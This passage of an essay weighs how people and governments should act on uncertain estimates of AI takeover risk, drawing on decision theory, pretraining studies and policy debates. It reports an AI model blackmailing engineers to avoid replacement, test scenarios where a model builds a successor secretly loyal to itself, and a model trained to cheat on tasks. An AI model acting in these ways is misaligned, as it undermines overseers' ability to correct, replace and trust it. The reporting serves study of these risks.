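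The same warning about AI could also make a government more or less willing to hold back, depending on whether it fears AI or its rival. Suppose both governments come to think that a race has a 50% chance of ending in an AI takeover that leaves them with nothing. This makes cooperation easier, because racing is now worth only 3 and each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other will. But suppose they instead conclude from the warnings that AI is immensely powerful, and each is confident that its own engineers could control it. If that raises the value of racing to 9, each will hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will too.

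The evidence on this is historical, because nobody can run an experiment with real governments. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a few. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force during the 1960s. The mistaken belief probably contributed to the build-up, but the two countries were real enemies with military and political reasons to build missiles, so it is hard to know how much smaller the build-up would have been without it.

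Satellites eventually let each side in the Cold War count the other's missiles, and an accurate count can end a race that rests on a mistake. A rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure from space. An official who wants to avoid a needless race therefore has more reason to support inspections, which would give both sides grounds for trust, than to say she trusts a rival when she doesn't.

### Text about dangerous AI

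Warnings about AI might affect the AI itself. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Researchers call an AI *misaligned* when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intend. Turner (2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a powerful model trained to predict essays about how powerful models will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals.

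In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this during pretraining. They pretrained four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying only the text about AI. One version saw ordinary web text, and another saw the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots. AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

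They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. For some of the questions, the artificial documents had covered similar situations. The researchers held others back to see whether any effect would spread. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

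| Training text | Questions similar to the artificial documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad AI had a small effect on similar questions and none on the others, while the stories of good AI had a large effect on both. The strongest evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does harm is that results improved when the researchers removed it. But their filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as depictions of AI villains, so it isn't clear that removing the gloomy part caused the improvement.

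After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI chose the misaligned action *less* often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the model remained worse after post-training. According to a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, later training on harmless material also undid some of the benefit of post-training, and models pretrained on negative text about AI became more misaligned again.

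These results all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. The models were too weak to be tested on long tasks with real tools, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance.

The AI company Anthropic has made a stronger claim about its own models. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail engineers after learning that it might be replaced. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives less specific evidence. The company had considered whether post-training accidentally rewarded such behaviour or failed to remove something learned in pretraining. It now thinks the second explanation is largely right, because nearly all its safety training at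 the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail occurred when a model was using tools to act on its own.

That would explain why post-training didn't stop the blackmail, but not which pretraining text the model had learned it from. It might have learned from stories about evil computers, or from the far more numerous stories about people who use blackmail to save themselves. Anthropic also found that documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This suggests that good examples help, as Tice and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that bad ones caused the blackmail.

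The AI Futures Project has an interest in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a possible takeover. Tice and colleagues used a passage from that scenario, among others, to write their test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the robots of science fiction. The group also describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that it constantly cheated on its tasks. The model did cheat more, but any post-training that dealt with its behaviour removed most of the increase.

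A reader of that post objected that a model might fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training hadn't covered. Anthropic's account of the blackmail supports the objection, since the behaviour appeared where the safety training had a gap. A system capable of taking control would probably meet many situations that nobody had trained it for.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, provide some of the best evidence on how easily later training overrides what a model has read. They had models choose crews for fictional trading ships. One large model first read 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a charter of fair rules. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the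 charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

The study didn't involve stories about evil AI, and the researchers warn that AI companies may use different methods. If the result does carry over, a little well-chosen training could undo the influence of many gloomy essays, which is reassuring. But it would also be risky to rely on cheerful ones. A developer who filled the training text with stories of loyal AI might lose the benefit through a small mistake later, and might not notice because the model's answers would still sound right.

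None of this gives individual writers a good reason to keep quiet. The artificial documents about bad AI in the Tice study totaled about 5.5 billion tokens. Matching them would take nearly 800,000 essays of 5,000 words (roughly 7,000 tokens each), and the leading companies use much larger training sets than the study did. The AI Futures Project considers its own writing a tiny part of the total, and even Turner doubts that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of tokens. Developers can do far more by leaving such text out of the training data or adding better examples. The AI Futures Project thinks that anyone who switches on a superintelligence and still has to worry about what people have written about AI has already failed.

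Even if the effect turned out to be large, it would be no reason to believe that the risk is low, because a model learns from a text whether or not anyone believes it. A novelist who thinks takeover is impossible could write the most harmful story, and Ruth could raise her private credence from 8% to 80% without adding anything to the training data.

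## Acting on an assumption one does not believe

James thought his climber had to believe he could make the leap. Often, though, people can plan as if something were true without believing it. Suppose Ruth is renovating her house, and a carpenter, a plumber and an electrician each tell her that their part of the work will cost between $8,000 and $12,000. She expects to pay about $30,000 altogether. But running out of money halfway would be a disaster, so when she works out whether she can afford to do everything at once, she assumes the total will be $36,000. If a friend offered her a prize for guessing the final bill, she would still guess $30,000.

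Ruth believes one figure but plans as if another were true, which philosophers call accepting it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Beliefs aren't supposed to vary like this. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's example of a man whose close friend insists he is innocent of a terrible crime, despite strong evidence against him. Out of loyalty, the man may take his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but he shouldn't do so on a jury, even though his opinion of the evidence can be the same in both cases.

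L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction between belief and acceptance, which inspired the one Alston uses to explain religious faith in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. For Cohen, a belief is an involuntary disposition that can be weak or strong, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. People who accept a claim must also accept any consequences of it that they can see. Bas van Fraassen applied the idea to science. In his view, a physicist can accept a theory about electrons without believing what it says about the electrons themselves, as long as she believes it is right about everything observable and commits herself to working with it.

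A person can also believe something and refuse to accept it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes a ladder is stable still checks it before climbing, because so much depends on its stability. Similarly, an AI company could believe its new model is safe but refuse to rely on that belief until outsiders have tested the model.

### Planning for the case where the work matters

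Ines, a researcher, is developing a way to detect when an AI system is planning to deceive people. She thinks there is only a 20% chance that reliable detection is possible at all. If it is, her work will raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 5 percentage points. If it isn't, her work will make no difference. The expected value of her work is therefore

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.01

or one percentage point. This is the same whether she feels hopeful or miserable, as long as her mood doesn't affect how well she works.

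Once Ines has chosen the project, she can sensibly plan each day as if detection were possible. Bratman describes a soldier who doubts that he will survive the day and says so in a letter that morning. The soldier then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to carry it out. He loses nothing by planning this way, because the plans matter only if he lives. He writes the letter with his doubts in mind, since it matters most if he dies.

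The assumption becomes dangerous when a choice also has effects in the case that Ines is ignoring. Suppose a second version of her method would detect more, but would require engineers to give AI systems more freedom during tests. That would do harm if detection turned out to be impossible. She could also give up on detection and work on limiting what AI systems can access, which would help in either case. These are the changes in the chance of avoiding a takeover, in percentage points:

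| | If detection is possible (20%) | If it is impossible (80%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | +5 | 0 | +1 |
| Second version | +6 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Limiting access | +2 | +2 | +2 |

If Ines assumed that detection was possible, she would rank the second version first and limiting access last, which is the reverse of the correct order. She can rely on the assumption when choosing between two ways of writing a piece of code, but not when choosing a project or deciding what risks other people should take.

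Cohen's point about consequences makes this more pressing. If Ines accepts that her method will work, and sees that a working method would make other safeguards unnecessary, she seems committed to dropping them. She can avoid this by using the assumption only in her laboratory, as the man in Bratman's example sets his loyalty aside in court.

Paglieri doubts that acceptance in Bratman's sense is a basic attitude separate from beliefs and goals. He thinks someone who budgets for the highest price simply believes that the price is possible and wants to avoid financial trouble. He likewise explains the soldier's plans by his beliefs and his wish to do his duty. The same account fits Ines, since her table contains only her credences and the effects she cares about. She can still use the assumption as a shortcut, because nobody has time to draw up a table for every small choice. But if Paglieri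 is right, the assumption can't justify anything that the full calculation wouldn't, so she should return to the calculation whenever much depends on her choice.

People reason similarly about slow projects that may come too late. In an August 2026 *FAQ*, the writer TsviBT defends reprogenetics, which would use reproductive and genetic technology to make future people more intelligent. Critics object that artificial general intelligence will arrive first. TsviBT answers that the work would have a large benefit even if that is likely. A two-thirds chance that AI makes the project irrelevant would reduce its expected value to a third, and good and mediocre projects often differ by more than that. That chance is therefore a poor reason to dismiss slow work without comparing it with alternatives, though a faster project may still be better.

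### Trying to win without expecting to

During the 2026 dispute about whether to state a p(doom), one participant imagined captaining a high school football team in a match against top professionals. The captain should try hard to win and think of unusual tactics, but would be foolish to expect a win. The participant expects AI to go badly, works to prevent it, and dislikes it when people treat the forecast as a character flaw.

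Anna Salamon (2024) describes this attitude in *Believing In*. She compares a belief to a bet on something that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a project on a crowdfunding site. People who believe in a new bakery give it their time and money and encourage others to join them, though they may not be very surprised if it fails. Their hopes should influence which projects they back but not what they predict. Announcing their support also often helps, because many projects can't start until enough people have joined.

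Salamon gives the example of writing a difficult email, which she aims to finish in three hours while predicting that it will take longer. The target helps her decide how long to spend looking for the right word. Her prediction has to allow for urgent phone calls and a broken printer, which are irrelevant to that decision.

To separate this from deception, she also suggests asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it. Suppose Ines tells a funder that she thinks detection has a 20% chance of being possible, but that she will spend five years on it because it would be so valuable. The funder can know all her reasons and still want to support her. But if she says the method will definitely work, and says so because confident people get more grants, the funder will lose interest on learning her reason.

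Some of Salamon's readers were less sure that the two attitudes are separate. One thought that "believing in" something was just a prediction that it would be worth the effort, combined with a public commitment. The same reader suspected that the three-hour target was an ordinary case of people fooling themselves because it helps them work. Salamon says she wouldn't bet on finishing in three hours, which suggests that she isn't fooling herself. Another reader, who finds her idea helpful, illustrated it with a friend who manages large projects partly because he has "delusion on his side". If that is accurate, the friend has a false belief and isn't an example of what Salamon recommends.

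### How many assumptions a plan can bear

Yudkowsky published the best-known warning about planning on unlikely assumptions on 1 April 2022, in an essay announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. Jeffrey Ladish (2022) says in his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, that Yudkowsky was serious about most of the essay, even though it came out on April Fools' Day.

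Yudkowsky wanted people to measure their work by how much it raised humanity's *log odds* of survival, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of surviving and the chance of not surviving. Going from 0.01% to 0.02% is about as much progress in log odds as going from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds. Log odds rise whenever the probability does, so two plans with known effects and the same starting point will come out in the same order whether they are ranked by probability or by log odds. The scale is useful mainly because it lets people see progress they can work for, even when the chance of survival rounds to zero both before and after their work.

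Yudkowsky also considers someone with a clever scheme that will probably fail. The person says everyone will die anyway if the scheme can't work, so they may as well assume it can. Yudkowsky answers that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. Whenever they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume it is false too, and they don't keep track of how many such assumptions they have made.

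Suppose a plan will work only if governments slow AI development, companies share their safety research and a new control method succeeds, and each has a 30% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. Even if the plan would then raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, its expected gain would be only about half a point. A project that added one point regardless of those three conditions would have nearly twice the expected gain.

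But the assumptions may not be independent. If governments slowed AI development, companies might be much more willing to share research, and researchers would have more time to develop the method. If each of the last two assumptions had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all three would be about 19%, and the plan would be worth nearly 4 points. So the planner needs to consider how likely each assumption is given the others, as well as how many there are.

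Yudkowsky would discount such plans much further. He says a scheme in an untested field that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none, because so many unforeseen things go wrong. He gives no record of past schemes to support this, and researchers who took it literally would hardly start anything. His advice about preparation is easier to accept. Unexpected good news is possible, but it is less likely to be the particular news that someone's scheme requires. People who have kept track of their real situation and haven't committed everything to one scheme will be better able to use whatever good news comes.

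Ladish agrees with most of the strategy but finds the talk of dying depressing. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save her. If there is only one, she should play as if she will draw it, because without it she will lose whatever she does.

Several commenters on Ladish's essay pointed out that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of all the ways to avoid a takeover. Someone who wrongly thinks there is only one way may take a dangerous gamble on it and ruin others that they never noticed. One commenter added that if things might turn out less badly than expected, ordinary careful play is usually better than a gamble. Another worried that a hundred people without shared leadership, each pursuing their own outs, would get in each other's way. Ladish warns against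 violent or reckless plans, but a commenter replied that a plan to do great damage is much easier to carry out than a plan to solve the problem, so only a few people would need to get this wrong to cause such damage.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must happen for humanity to survive. Suppose the slowdown, the sharing of research and the control method are all necessary, and the overall chance of survival is 2.7%. A researcher who raises the method's chance from 30% to 40% raises the overall chance to 3.6%. This is worth doing even though she expects the other two to fail. His warning doesn't apply to her, because every successful plan would need the same three things. But specialists easily convince themselves that their own field is essential, so she should check that all three really are necessary.

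### Different projects without different beliefs

If every researcher chose the most promising approach, they might all choose the same one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on a less promising approach. Suppose ten researchers agree that only one of two control methods can work, with a 60% chance that it is method A and a 40% chance that it is method B. Each researcher who works on the right method has a 30% chance of perfecting it, independently of the others. If all ten work on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 58%. If six work on A and four on B, it is about 83%.

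The four who work on B don't need to believe in it any more than the others do. Suppose six people have already chosen A and three have chosen B. The tenth would raise the chance of success by about 2 percentage points if she joined A and about 4 if she joined B. She can think A is more likely to work and still see that she would be more useful on B.

Kevin Zollman (2010) gives differences of belief a larger role in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. He simulated scientists who always used the method they currently thought best and learned from each other's results. If a few unlucky results made the better method look worse, everyone might abandon it and never discover the mistake. This was less likely when the scientists heard from fewer colleagues or began with stronger opinions, because somebody usually kept trying the better method. But when they both heard from fewer colleagues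 and began with stronger opinions, they could go on disagreeing for too long. Zollman compares the premature abandonment of a better method with research on stomach ulcers. Scientists largely dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers after a 1954 study failed to find any, and returned to it only in the 1980s.

The scientists in Zollman's model need stubborn beliefs because they never work on a method they consider second best. Real people can work on such a method, especially if a funder pays them to. Stubborn beliefs also make a group's opinions less informative. Suppose the four researchers on method B persuade themselves that it has an 80% chance of being right, while the other six still say 40%. A government that averages the ten answers will get 56% and conclude that B is probably right, although the evidence favours A. If people can work well on something they expect to fail, it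 would be better for them to work on different projects while sharing the same honest estimates.

### Whether people can keep the two apart

The evidence that people can act on an assumption they don't believe comes mostly from self-reports. Salamon says she learned to separate her targets from her predictions by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. This was hard at first, partly because missing a target hurt her pride. She thinks teams could learn it too, but doesn't know how well it would work. One commenter on Ladish's essay thought that people who base their plans on convenient assumptions a couple of times end up living in a fantasy world.

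People may not notice when an assumption has turned into a belief, because it will simply seem true to them. Ines could guard against this by writing down her credence that detection is possible every few months and showing it to a colleague who has no stake in the project. Suppose she gets a result that is twice as likely if detection is possible as if it isn't. Her credence should then rise from 20% to about 33%. If she writes 60%, she has probably begun to believe her working assumption. Before she has spent years on the project, she could also decide which results would make her stop.

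Low expectations may also weaken effort. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's essay, warns that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions would be better than others. Ladish reported that a leading safety researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But one reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that learning that nobody knew what to do had finally convinced them to work on the problem.

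Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed close to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. His reduced effort may partly reflect discouragement, but it could also be partly sensible, because the same effort may achieve less when the chance of success is close to zero. In the experiments on optimism, optimistic people persisted longer without doing much better, which also suggests that effort depends somewhat on expectations.

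Optimism can also lead people to stop working on the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative research. Another researcher, David Dalrymple, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Someone who puts the risk at 45% would expect a method that removes a tenth of it to reduce it by 4.5 percentage points, but someone who puts it at 6.5% would expect a reduction of only 0.65 points. So encouraging hope may not keep people working if it leads them to think that others have the problem under control.

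If someone can't keep an assumption separate from their beliefs, working in low spirits may be better than working with false confidence. Suppose that knowing the odds makes Ines a fifth less effective, so the first version of her method adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover instead of 1. If she convinces herself that detection is possible, she will get her energy back but choose the second version, which adds only 0.4. Her false confidence would do less harm if somebody else chose the version and decided how much to trust it.

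## Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

Ines can plan on whatever assumption suits her work, as long as it guides only her own project. A government has to choose one policy for everybody, including people who put the risk of an AI takeover at 0.1% and people who put it at 25%. Some citizens will say that all such figures are worthless. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to saying so on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), where he argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that its development should go ahead.

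### Whether ignorance is reassuring

Cowen compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would do. It helped bring about the scientific revolution, and he suggests it also contributed to the wars of religion, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep the press. He thinks people are just as bad at predicting the long-term effects of AI, so he considers every specific story about its future unlikely, including the one in which it destroys humanity, and recommends "radical agnosticism". He also distrusts long arguments about the danger, because describing how everything might end is easier than describing how a changed world might keep functioning. He therefore expects people who keep arguing to become gloomier whether or not the danger is real.

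Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay where we are, because the long calm most living Americans have known is ending anyway. In his view, if upheaval is coming, people might as well get the benefits of AI in return. He adds that waiting could let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He still supports alignment work, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it.

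Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be comforted by being unable to predict what it would do.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and considers three. The first is that major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so this one probably won't. Alexander replies that someone could just as easily count the times a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before it. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study were also divided over which reference class to use. The second version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But those outcomes needn't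 be equally likely, and anyone could make an alien starship seem safer by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. The third is that people should assume a danger is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander responds with the example of doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen is right that each detailed story is unlikely, but a takeover could happen in many ways. If a thousand stories each have a one in 10,000 chance of coming true, and at most one can, the chance that one of them does is 10%.

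Alexander says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance of being true. The rule has a similar weakness to Pettigrew's rule for people with no evidence, because the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. But Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for AI. He put the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about the arguments, and he wanted Cowen to give a number for "distant possibility".

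Alexander shows that not knowing the risk doesn't make it low. But Cowen's claim, which Alexander hardly discusses, is that the alternatives to going ahead are no safer, not that everything will be fine. To support it, Cowen has to predict that AI will bring immense benefits, that a pause would help China more than it helped safety, and that governments won't cooperate. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, he should be agnostic about these claims too.

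Cowen's argument is also only about halting or slowing AI. A country can go ahead with AI and still pay for the safety programme that costs 1 unit. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out that engineers can tell in advance that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down, even if nobody can say much about a technology's long-term effects. Cowen later said, in the interview announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, but that claim concerns the burden of proof and doesn't make the risk smaller.

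His agnosticism can be read more sympathetically as a real disagreement about method, which is how *0. Introduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it. If historical change is very complex and depends heavily on circumstances, people may overestimate how well anyone can forecast it. This is a good reason to be less sure of any figure, whether 0.1% or 33%, but it doesn't settle how someone that unsure should describe the risk.

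### Belief, plausibility and probability

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes a way to choose a policy without an agreed probability in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its sides. Probability handles randomness well, but he thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

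Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could describe your chance of rolling a star in three ways:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. You know of one star among six sides, so your belief in a star is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a claim. Two of the six sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
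- A natural *probability* is 1/3, because one in three of the sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, which measures your ignorance about the die's three unseen sides. If you looked at them, the gap would close and all three figures would be the same.

In this technical sense, belief in a claim and belief in its opposite need not add up to one. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports an 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man.

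The probability of 1/3 is natural but not required, because it assumes that the unseen sides are like the seen ones. Someone who thinks each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank will expect 1.5 more stars, which makes the probability 2.5/6, or about 42%. That person has the same belief and plausibility as someone who chooses 1/3, since those depend only on what they have seen.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 100%, for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. Two experts, Hana and Victor, can then both say 25% and mean very different things:

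| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Victor | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Hana and Victor both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. Hana claims to know everything that bears on the odds, so she thinks only chance remains. Victor has very little evidence, and it counts three to one against catastrophe. A government that heard only their estimates wouldn't know that further research could easily change Victor's and should hardly affect Hana's.

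Victor's 25% is also much shakier than Hana's. He gets it by assuming that the 99.6% he doesn't know would divide in the same way as the 0.4% he does. If he instead split that 99.6% evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, his probability would nearly double, to 49.9%, without his learning anything.

Lohn shows that people who assign very different probabilities to a catastrophe could agree about the evidence for it. The sceptics in the 2023 study began at about 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. Both groups could have a belief in catastrophe of 0.05% if the sceptics had 49.95% of evidence against it and the concerned group had only 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible. The groups' different reference classes suggest that they disagreed about the case for catastrophe too.

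When a government combines experts' opinions, the result depends on whether the experts' remaining uncertainty reflects ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each has evidence that the other lacks. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because the experts have independent reasons to worry and no evidence against catastrophe. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine the opinions. The government couldn't tell which result was right from the 15% and 20% figures alone. If the experts have read the same papers, neither result is right, and Lohn recommends something closer to an average.

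Lohn admits that these rules sometimes produce paradoxes, and that experts' judgments of belief and plausibility are as hard to check as their probabilities. He advises officials to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

This would help by showing what kind of evidence is missing, and it would clarify the dispute between Cowen and Alexander. Suppose they both assigned 1% to evidence for a takeover, 4% to evidence against it, and 95% to ignorance. Cowen could stress that belief in a takeover is only 1%, and Alexander that its plausibility is 96%. But the government still wouldn't know whether to buy its safety programme, which is worth the money if the risk is above 5%. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies. That would often be a mistake,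 since a claim can have a high plausibility simply because nobody has studied it.

### A range of credences

Philosophers have another way to represent ignorance. Suppose one bag holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and another holds 100 balls that are black or white in unknown proportions. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather bet on the bag with the known proportions, whichever colour they have to bet on. A credence of 50% in drawing black from either bag leaves out the fact that the proportions are known for only one of them.

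An *imprecise credence* is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If Ruth would defend any figure from 0.5% to 24% for takeover, she could give that whole range as her credence. When she gets new evidence, she updates every probability in the set. Evidence that is twice as likely if a takeover is coming would raise the lowest from 0.5% to 1% and the highest from 24% to 39%. Every probability in the set would go up, but the range would be wider.

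Ruth's range settles some choices. The moratorium has a positive expected net benefit only at probabilities above 26%, so every member of her committee rejects it. The programme has a positive expected net benefit at probabilities above 5%, so the committee splits, and Ruth needs another rule to decide. She could act on the highest probability in the range, 24%, and support the programme, since its expected net benefit would be 3.8. Or she could treat any choice as acceptable if at least one member of the committee favours it, which would let her either support or reject the programme.

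The permissive rule can let you pass up a guaranteed gain, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga described in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose your credence in some claim runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that wins you $15 if the claim is false and loses you $10 if it is true. Right afterwards, they offer you another that wins you $15 if it is true and loses you $10 if it is false. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever happens. The first bet is good only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence would take at least one. But your range extends past both limits, so the permissive rule lets you refuse both and give up a certain $5.

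Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that if you know both bets are coming, you should consider them as a pair. That is a fair answer when the bets are a minute apart. But a government seldom knows what it will have to decide next year, so it could more easily make the same mistake, rejecting a precaution because the risk may be low and rejecting a profitable use of AI because the risk may be high. To avoid this, it needs to use its range of probabilities consistently from one decision to the next.

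### Policies that suit rival forecasts

A *robust policy* does acceptably well across a wide range of risk levels, so people can support it without agreeing on how high the risk is. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, recommends using software to generate thousands of scenarios, then looking for policies that perform well in almost all of them. It suggests making these policies adaptable too, so that planners can change course as events unfold.

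Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robust policies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, but they don't expect to persuade people who foresee superintelligence, and they doubt that a compromise between the two views would work. Letting only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI may reduce the danger from a superintelligence, but it increases the danger from people who misuse AI, because it concentrates power. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects.

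They also reject cost-benefit calculations like Ruth's, which multiply a probability by a loss. They say nobody knows the probability, how much good a restriction would do, or even whether it would do good or harm. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

Their main recommendation is *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They sort the measures that would increase it into four groups:

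1. Protecting the foundations of society that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, and rules that make developers disclose more.
3. Direct defences, such as early warning systems, reports of accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
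4. Spreading AI and the control of it more widely, including through open models and competing regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these should help whatever happens with AI. They concede that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still cautiously recommend doing so for now and advise governments to be ready to change course.

That recommendation fails their own test, since it could do serious harm if their view of AI is wrong. It would also be hard to reverse, because once a company releases an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the numbers that make it work, and no government could find and delete every copy.

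Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system trying to take control of the hospital's computers. So resilience can lower the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds. But part of resilience is recovering after harm is done, and people couldn't recover from a lasting takeover.

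In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes several steps in the case for treating AI as normal. It objects to classing some risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. It also rejects the claim that careful institutions will slow AI's spread, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. If the least cautious users set the pace, defenders will have less time to prepare than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

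The two groups still found a good deal to agree on. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published in November 2025. The three authors from the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. All five supported these measures:

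- Research on alignment, along with other ways to control AI systems in case alignment fails.
- Treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Keeping current AI from controlling things like nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions on its own.
- Independent audits, published safety reports, and protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
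- More expertise in government, and a watch for companies that secretly use AI to make rapid improvements in AI.

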